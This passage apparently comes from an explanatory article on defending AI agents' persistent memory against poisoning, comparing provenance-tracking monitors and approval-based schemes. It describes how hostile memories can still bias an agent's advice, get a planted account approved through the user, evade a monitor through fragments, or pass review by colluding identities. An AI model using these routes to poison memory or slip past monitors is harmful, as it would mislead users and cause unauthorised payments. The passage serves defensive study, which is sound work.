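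Coarse records cause a milder version of the same problem. Motwani's labels covered whole sessions, so retracting a hostile document would also remove legitimate facts from the same session. Still, with the labels, none of the planted items that the models had saved survived attempts to retract their sources, compared with 67–93% without them.

*memorywire* (2026) also found that origin was the best guide for cleaning up. It scored seven recovery methods on a scale from 0 to 1, where doing nothing or deleting everything scores 0. Removing entries that came from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while searching for suspicious content scored 0.036.

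An operator can save work by repairing only some of the memories derived from a corrected one. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents that rebuilt only the memories a corrected fact had made wrong needed 44–57% fewer rebuilds, with almost no loss of accuracy. Selective repair is riskier after an attack, because a hostile source may have influenced a memory without making it false.

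Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes.

### What untrusted content can still change

By design, TMA-NM doesn't protect the agent's answers. Louck reports that attackers could still bias them about as easily as before. A hostile memory can therefore make an agent recommend a worse supplier, describe a safe product as dangerous or adopt a more alarmed tone.

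Bad advice can also lead the user to authorize a forbidden action. Suppose the agent tells the user that the supplier now uses account B, and the user replies, "Then pay account B." The account now comes from a trusted channel, so its link to the attacker is again lost and the monitor allows the payment. Showing the source next to the advice would help only if the user reads it.

PerMIT goes further and hides untrusted text from the agent that makes decisions. That agent sees only a reference number until someone approves the exact text. Jiang and colleagues prove that hidden content can affect the agent's behaviour only by changing what appears on the approval screen, and they have checked the central proof by computer for runs of any length. But once someone approves a false claim, the agent can read and believe it.

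The monitor may also miss an attack that changes an action without supplying its critical value. If a hostile note persuades the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, the account number still comes from the trusted register. Louck acknowledges that the monitor might also fail to connect an account number to its sources if the agent pieced it together from several harmless-looking fragments.

### Promoting what the public teaches

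Some agents have to act on what they learn from the public. For example, a coding agent may learn the only known repair for a bug from a forum. TMA-NM would never promote that repair based on forum posts alone, even if 1,000 people confirmed it, because none of them is a trusted source.

Even trusted sources count separately only if they are independent. Louck requires different operators and no shared supplier of data, so two services that copy the same register count as one. In tests where the attacker controlled two linked sources, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor counted them separately and none if it recognised the link. Attacks also succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks, but would mean asking the user more questions.

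PerMIT offers a way to promote shared knowledge by counting approvals from ordinary users. An entry becomes available to everyone after N approvals from different identities. If an attacker controls f of those identities and each honest reviewer catches a hostile entry with probability q, the chance that it passes without a rejection is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f)

With N = 10 and q = 50%, this is 0.8% for an attacker with three identities and 25% for one with eight. An attacker with ten identities needs no honest approvals. This is a budgeted bound that depends on how hard it is to get another identity.

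Disputed entries can also return through a review panel, which adds to the risk. In one example, Jiang and colleagues calculate that an attempt has at most a 0.9% chance of success in total. If attempts were independent and each reached that limit, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. PerMIT restricts how often each identity can submit entries, so those attempts would take time.

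The formula also assumes that honest reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all run the same language model and miss the same entries, the chance in the example with three hostile identities rises from 0.8% to 50%, so Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. In their live test, none of 12 planted entries gained enough approvals, but each community used agents from a single model family. A more careful attacker could look for an entry that fools one reviewer, and the others would then probably approve it too.
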